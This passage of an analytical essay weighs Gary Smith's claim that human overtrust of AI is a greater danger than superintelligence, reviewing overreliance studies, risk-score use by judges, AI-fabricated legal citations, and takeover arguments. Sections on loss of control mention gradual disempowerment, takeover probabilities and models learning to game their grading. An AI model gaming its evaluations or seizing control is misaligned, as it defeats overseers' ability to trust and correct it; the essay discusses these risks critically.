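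The same limit applies to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the color of a cartoon turtle. The researchers chose an LLM that got such questions wrong almost every time. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, they declined 36% of the time without the LLM and 6% when they could consult it. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the third, people with the LLM were right 10% of the time, compared with 28% for those without it, yet their average confidence was 76 instead of 30. Stronger models such as GPT-5.5 often answered most of these questions correctly, so participants who were used to such models had some reason to expect help.

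*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes three experiments in which 1,372 people worked on puzzles adapted from a test in which the obvious answer is usually wrong. Participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to the Ars Technica report *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking*. Shaw and Nave found that people accepted faulty reasoning more often if they trusted AI more or scored lower on reasoning ability.

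### Warnings, money, explanations and expertise

Jones and colleagues warned every student who talked to the LLM that it might be wrong and told them to think critically. The study had no unwarned group, so we can't tell whether the warning helped, but it did not solve the problem.

Putting money at stake helps a little. In one experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues paid people ten cents for each right answer, took away ten cents for each wrong one and reminded them of this before every question. People then consulted the LLM on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their share of right answers rose from 11% to 16%. They declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, but people with the same stakes and no LLM declined 41% of the time.

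*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that an AI's explanations do not reliably make people reject its bad advice and sometimes make them trust it more. This is unsurprising if people are persuaded by arguments. Explanations that point to something the user can check seem to help more. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) found that trivia players dropped their own wrong answers 12% more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues in the question.

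Expertise offers only limited protection against trusting an AI too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another medical review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. An AI that was wrong this often would be a poor product, but a hospital could not count on its senior staff to catch the errors.

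Experts also sometimes trust computers too little. Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions and advice to 70 American national security professionals, who largely ignored the advice. When offered an algorithm's advice, they forecast less accurately than members of the public did. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to an LLM scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. Some of the physicians with access may have trusted the LLM too little and rejected its correct answers, but they may also have asked it poor questions.

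The trivia players came closest to trusting AI the right amount. Gor and colleagues studied 23 experienced players who competed in teams with AI teammates. Each team chose an answer before seeing two AI suggestions. The teams missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from a correct suggestion, and wrong suggestions misled them 1.7% of the time. They had advantages that most chatbot users lack, since they knew the subject, answered first and kept seeing how their AI teammates performed. Even so, when one AI repeated a team's mistake, the team passed up the correct answer 64.5% of the time.

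### Judges, lawyers and a school in Minab

Bail and sentencing are on Smith's list of decisions that computers should not make, and American judges have used risk scores in both for years. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson (2018) examined more than a million criminal cases from Kentucky, where a 2011 law made the scores a mandatory part of bail decisions. Judges changed how they set bail and released slightly more people, but they eventually returned to their old habits. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that Virginia defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones. But judges there were still lenient with young defendants despite their high risk, and they too seemed to use the scores less over time.

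Judges who ignored the scores often made worse predictions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) estimates that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it at bail hearings, while the other 10% did better. Sentencing is harder to assess because a judge may be lenient with a 19-year-old for being less to blame, whatever the risk. Still, none of this suggests that judges let computers decide for them.

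Lawyers' use of AI is better evidence for Smith's claim. Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* collects decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, usually fake citations. It also includes some cases where AI use was only alleged. According to the legal software company Vaquill AI, the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. Paying for a specialist tool doesn't remove the risk. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a finding that legal research systems invent material at rates of 17% to 33%.

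The database includes only fake citations that a court noticed, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants have prepared with AI, so it can't show how common the failure is. But most of its entries are plain cases of overtrust. These people could have resolved Smith's dilemma in the usual way, by checking the answer, because looking up a citation takes minutes and would have revealed the error.

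The most serious allegation of overtrust concerns an American strike during the 2026 war on Iran that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, whose Maven system helped select targets, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Until it does, the strike can't be counted as evidence for or against Smith's premise.

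### Which form of the premise holds up

The evidence supports the premise that people follow a computer's wrong answers when the system argues well for them and nothing soon reveals the mistake, but not that people defer to computers in general. This fits chatbots better than the scoring software that Smith attacked in 2018. A risk score resembles the bare message in the Jones experiment, which swayed few people who already had a firm opinion, and judges usually have one. Hiring may be different. The Xerox Services managers who no longer wanted to interview applicants had not yet formed an opinion of them, and the score saved the managers the work of forming one.

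## Whether overtrust is a greater danger than superintelligence

Even if people trust chatbots too much, that may not be the "real" danger. Smith contrasts this danger with the fear that machines far more capable than humans will escape human control. People who take this fear seriously often call it an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects.

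### What Smith has said about a takeover

The bookseller's description of Smith's *The AI Delusion* presents the fear of superintelligence much as films do, as a fear that machines will "decide to protect themselves" by enslaving or eliminating us. In November 2018, ThinkAdvisor asked Smith for proof that computers lack common sense. He replied that a computer would not know what you meant if you asked whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with your eyes closed, and added, "So how can computers take over the world?" Smith himself reported that by March 2022 GPT-3 was answering the question about the stairs sensibly.

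In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI labs in an open letter to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May, Sam Altman, Bill Gates and many others signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

Smith answered both within weeks. In *The LLM Deep Fake*, published in Mind Matters, he wrote that "fretting about hypothetical long-run existential threats" diverts attention from the algorithms that already help decide who gets a job or a loan. He attributed the warnings to financial motives, saying that AI companies can raise more money if AI seems powerful, and that social media platforms, which profit from bots, and firms that use black-box algorithms both welcome the distraction of regulators.

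Someone's motive for giving a warning doesn't settle whether the warning is true. A desire to sell AI products also explains some of the warnings poorly. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, said in November 2026 that AI labs should stop their work on better algorithms "right now".

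Smith gave his second answer, about the technology, in Mind Matters' *Large Language Models* (April 2025). He quoted both warnings and argued that further training brings sharply diminishing returns, as a tenth chemistry book teaches less than the first. LLMs were therefore "not going to be as powerful as was hoped, or feared". He also criticized a 2022 paper whose graphs seemed to show accuracy rising sharply once models grew large enough. Smith said the graphs created an illusion of acceleration because they used a logarithmic scale, on which equal steps multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

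A logarithmic scale can mislead in this way. Suppose a model's test score rises from 10 to 20 to 40 as its parameters grow from 1 billion to 4 billion to 16 billion. On the logarithmic scale, the three points are evenly spaced and the curve bends upward, but the first 3 billion extra parameters added 3.3 points per billion and the next 12 billion added only 1.7 per billion. Diminishing returns need not remove the danger, because a company that quadruples its model again may double the score again. Much then depends on how long the company can afford to continue. The mathematical proofs and freelance work of 2026 also suggest that LLMs could improve much more than Smith expected.

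Smith did not discuss a central argument for the warnings in either answer. The argument is that a very capable system could do enormous harm by pursuing the wrong goals, whether or not it thinks like a human. In Mind Matters in June 2026, he listed the "collateral damage" of LLMs, including scams, disinformation, weaker education and "risky AI buddies", but did not mention extinction.

### Impossible, not here yet, or less important

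Smith's statement that the danger is "not that computers are smarter than us" could mean that superintelligence is impossible, that it doesn't exist today, or that it is a smaller danger than overtrust. His texts give some support to each reading, but the three claims need very different evidence.

Some early readers took Smith to mean that superintelligence is impossible. Matthews (2018), in *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, summarized the book as arguing that machines "are not, and cannot be" more intelligent than we are. Smith came close to this in a January 2025 podcast, Mind Matters' *The Hype and Limitations of Generative AI*. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could do anything a human can do, and agreed with the host, Robert Marks, that AI would never have the creativity the term originally implied. But he later advised against trusting LLMs with anything important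 until there is proof that "we've actually figured out how to get AGI", which suggests he thinks AGI may be possible. In Mind Matters' *The AI Hype Machine Just Rolls On, Living on Exhaust* (2024), he urged people to find ways for computers to truly understand words and wrote, "We are still far from that goal." His usual position seems to be that LLMs will not lead to AGI, rather than that AGI is impossible.

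The philosopher Edward Feser went further in his review of the book for City Journal, concluding that the real danger from machines is "that they will always remain infinitely dumber" than us, not that they might become smarter. Feser compares a computer to a slide rule, which doesn't comprehend the numbers on its surface, and argues that better software cannot change this. He is more careful at the start of the review, where he says AI will never produce real intelligence as long as the field keeps its basic assumptions. Feser also places the danger in the machine's stupidity rather than in people's beliefs. Smith's version is better here, because a slide rule endangers nobody until someone relies on it for a job it can't do.

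Smith's December 2019 essay for Oxford University Press refers to "the real danger today", and he used "today" again in 2023 and 2024. The word limits him to the more modest claim that superintelligence isn't a danger now, which is much easier to defend but doesn't contradict most people who fear superintelligence. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Nick Bostrom, describes his book *Superintelligence* as a warning about what true AI might do "if it is realized". That warning is about a possible future, so someone could consistently agree with both Smith and Bostrom.

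Smith's complaint about distraction comes closest to saying that superintelligence is the smaller danger. However, he calls overtrust immediate and superintelligence hypothetical without estimating the size of either danger. Suppose the chance of extinction from AI is one in 1,000. With about 8 billion people alive, that is equivalent to an expected 8 million deaths, and bad loan and bail decisions would have to do an enormous amount of harm to match it. To rank overtrust higher, Smith would have to either think the chance is far lower, which brings him back toward calling the danger impossible, or reject this kind of calculation. He would have some grounds for rejecting it, because nobody can measure the chance and anyone can make a danger look huge by choosing a high enough number. But then he would also have no basis for calling superintelligence the smaller danger.

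Smith's claim about attention could be true even if superintelligence is the larger danger. He would need evidence that worrying about extinction leads people to do less about biased algorithms, and he offers none.

### The tree and the axe

Smith argues that computers will not take over the world because they would have to understand it to do so, and they do not understand it. If both premises are true and remain true, the fear of a takeover is misplaced.

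He illustrates the second premise with this sentence: "I can't cut that tree down with that axe ..." Here "it" means the tree, but if "thick" is replaced with "small", "it" means the axe. People see this at once because they know what trees and axes are. Computer scientists call such pairs Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd of Stanford. In his 2019 essay for Oxford University Press, Smith also paraphrases a quip by Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, that a machine is hardly going to conquer the world if it can't tell what "it" means in a simple sentence.

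Etzioni had put the argument more plainly in 2016, when he told GeekWire that the idea of an AI takeover "just has no foundation" because AI systems had done only very narrow tasks.

Programs were bad at these sentences when Smith wrote his book. Mind Matters' *AI Is No Match for Ambiguity* (2019), by Marks, cites the book for a success rate slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the original 285 examples to 2018, at 57.1%. The language model RoBERTa reached 90.1% in 2019 after extra training. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), by Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, reports that several systems had passed 90% by then. So the quip was already going out of date when Smith published it that December.

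This doesn't prove that the programs understood trees. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* notes that programs can exploit weaknesses in the test without having human-level intelligence. Etzioni told Stanford HAI that GPT-3 did not understand a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old does. But the quip gave a specific failure as the reason machines could not take over, and that failure went away within about a year. If passing the test is weak evidence of understanding, the test no longer helps either side much, and Smith has to defend his other premise, that a takeover requires understanding.

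### Goals instead of understanding

People who warn about superintelligence usually define intelligence by results. An essay in Motherboard defines it as the ability "to acquire and use effective means to achieve some end", so even a cockroach dodging a broom has some. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists compares humanity's position with that of ants. People building a suburb can destroy ant colonies simply because they are more powerful than the ants and their goals are incompatible. On this view, the danger depends on a system's abilities and goals. Whether it knows what words mean, in Smith's sense, matters only if not knowing limits what it can do.

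Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, define intelligence as the work of predicting and steering the world. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that this definition assumes its conclusion. The objection has some force, because calling a machine superintelligent in this sense already grants that it can steer the world better than we can. The definition can't show that such a machine will ever exist, but it does show that Smith and the people he criticizes mean partly different things by "intelligence."

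Smith's favorite examples count against the idea that winning requires understanding. Nigel Richards beat French speakers at French Scrabble without knowing French, and the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Smith accepts this but replies that moving a bishop is very different from deciding whether to take a job or buy a house. So his premise must be that success outside games requires understanding. That is a reasonable conjecture, but it could apply to fewer tasks now that LLMs have produced research results and done freelance work. Nobody knows whether taking power from humans requires understanding.

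Crooked Timber's *Do As Do Does, Part Deux* (2023) gives Smith better support. It argues that even if a program may seem to make small plans that succeed, it doesn't follow that it will soon seem to make big ones. A child who makes small plans tends to grow into an adult who makes big ones, but a painting of that child does not. The logic is sound, and a chatbot's fluent text is weak evidence of what it will do later. Measured progress is stronger evidence, and AI agents became much better at real freelance projects within about a year. Paintings don't improve like this, but freelance projects still involve far smaller plans than overthrowing a government would.

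### How overtrust could lead to a loss of control

Overtrust could lead to a takeover, although Smith treats the two as rival dangers. If officials and managers hand over important decisions because they think computers are smarter, as Smith says they do, a capable system with bad goals will already have much of the power it would otherwise need to seize.

The slow version of this idea is called gradual disempowerment. A firm or government gives AI one task after another because each change saves time or money, and competitors who refuse fall behind. Eventually people lack the skill to do the work themselves and lose the influence they had because they were needed. This can happen without any single system being hostile or superintelligent. On this account, the overtrust Smith warns about is an early stage of the loss of control he considers far-fetched.

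Christiano warns of a faster danger. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Constantin reports that Christiano puts the chance of a takeover in the next year at about 10%. If a takeover requires such a system and the two estimates cover the same period, they imply about a 30% chance that the system's arrival would lead to a takeover that year.

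Christiano's explanation does not depend on people overrating AI. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he worried that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

In June 2026 Smith discussed a version of this problem from economics, Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He wrote that when Soviet planners told factories how many nails to produce, the factories made tiny, useless ones. He was mocking companies that ranked employees by their use of LLMs, but the law also applies to a model that learns to get high scores from its grader. A developer who takes those scores as proof that the model is safe is overtrusting it, and far more is at stake than with a bad loan.

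### Failed forecasts and visible harm

Smith has good reason to be wary of forecasts like Christiano's. Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer and Nobel laureate in economics, predicted in 1965 that machines would do any work a man can do within 20 years. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. In 1973 a British report found that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers promised, and funding shrank. Elon Musk guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, and Altman predicted in November 2024 that AGI would arrive in 2025. The best AI agent of October 2025 still fell short of a professional's standard on nearly all freelance projects, so neither forecast came true.

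These failures are a reason to doubt anyone's predicted dates, but they are weaker evidence that the event will never happen, since people can be wrong about the timing of something several times before it happens. Skeptics have also been wrong. Marks, who believes some abilities will always be beyond AI, told Smith in the 2025 podcast that it had done "a lot more in the last few years than I figured it could".

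Christiano also differs from Simon and Minsky in giving a probability. If 2027 passes without a takeover, that won't show that his 10% estimate was wrong, because he put the chance of no takeover at 90%. His forecast is therefore harder to refute, and Smith could fairly say that it is also harder to test.

Overtrust is much easier to study than superintelligence. Courts can count fake citations, employers can compare a hiring program with their interviewers, and both can quickly change their practices. Nobody can yet run such tests on a superintelligence. This is a good reason to work on overtrust now, even for someone who thinks it is the smaller danger.

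### When people stop learning to think

In Mind Matters' *Yes, Large Language Models May Soon be Smarter than Humans…* (May 2025), Smith said he had changed his mind. He had once hoped that ChatGPT would push teachers to abandon questions about facts and teach critical thinking, which would widen the gap between human and artificial intelligence. He now thought the gap might close because human intelligence would decline as people let the models think for them. He did not think the models were becoming more intelligent.

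Smith's evidence came from two classes. A friend told him about a professor whose 13 students all promised not to use ChatGPT for an essay. All 13 used it, and none noticed that its answer was wrong. In Smith's own finance class, students had to assess ChatGPT's advice on a car loan. ChatGPT compared only the total interest, the same mistake GPT-5 made in his later test. The students corrected its arithmetic but accepted its reasoning, although the value of having money sooner was a main lesson of the course.

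Both stories are plausible examples of overtrust, but they don't show that LLMs made the students worse at thinking. Smith had no comparison with students who had never used an LLM, and some students misunderstood finance long before ChatGPT. Another team in the same course had correctly answered a similar question about when to start collecting a pension.

He extended the worry beyond school in the Mind Matters article *LLMs Are Bad at Good Things, Good at Bad Things*. He accused AI companies of profiting from dependence, as tobacco companies did, and noted that OpenAI gave students free access to its paid service just when they had papers due and exams to take. He also feared that people attached to AI friends would lose interest in other people. One of his examples is a Greek woman who filed for divorce after ChatGPT "read" infidelity in a photo of her husband's coffee grounds.

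The new claim is hard to reconcile with Smith's account of intelligence. A student who copies every essay from ChatGPT still knows what trees and axes are, so the student understands more than the program in Smith's sense. The program can become smarter than the student only if "smarter" refers to performance, which is how people who fear superintelligence use the word.

It also weakens his original contrast, because acting on the mistaken belief that computers are smarter than us could help make it true. The person in the earlier example gets 70 of 100 decisions right, and her machine gets 60 right. If she always follows the machine, she gets 10 fewer right, which is overtrust. After some years without practice, she might get only 50 right on her own. Following the same machine would then gain her 10, so it would no longer count as overtrust, even though she would still make 10 more mistakes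 than she did before she started using it.
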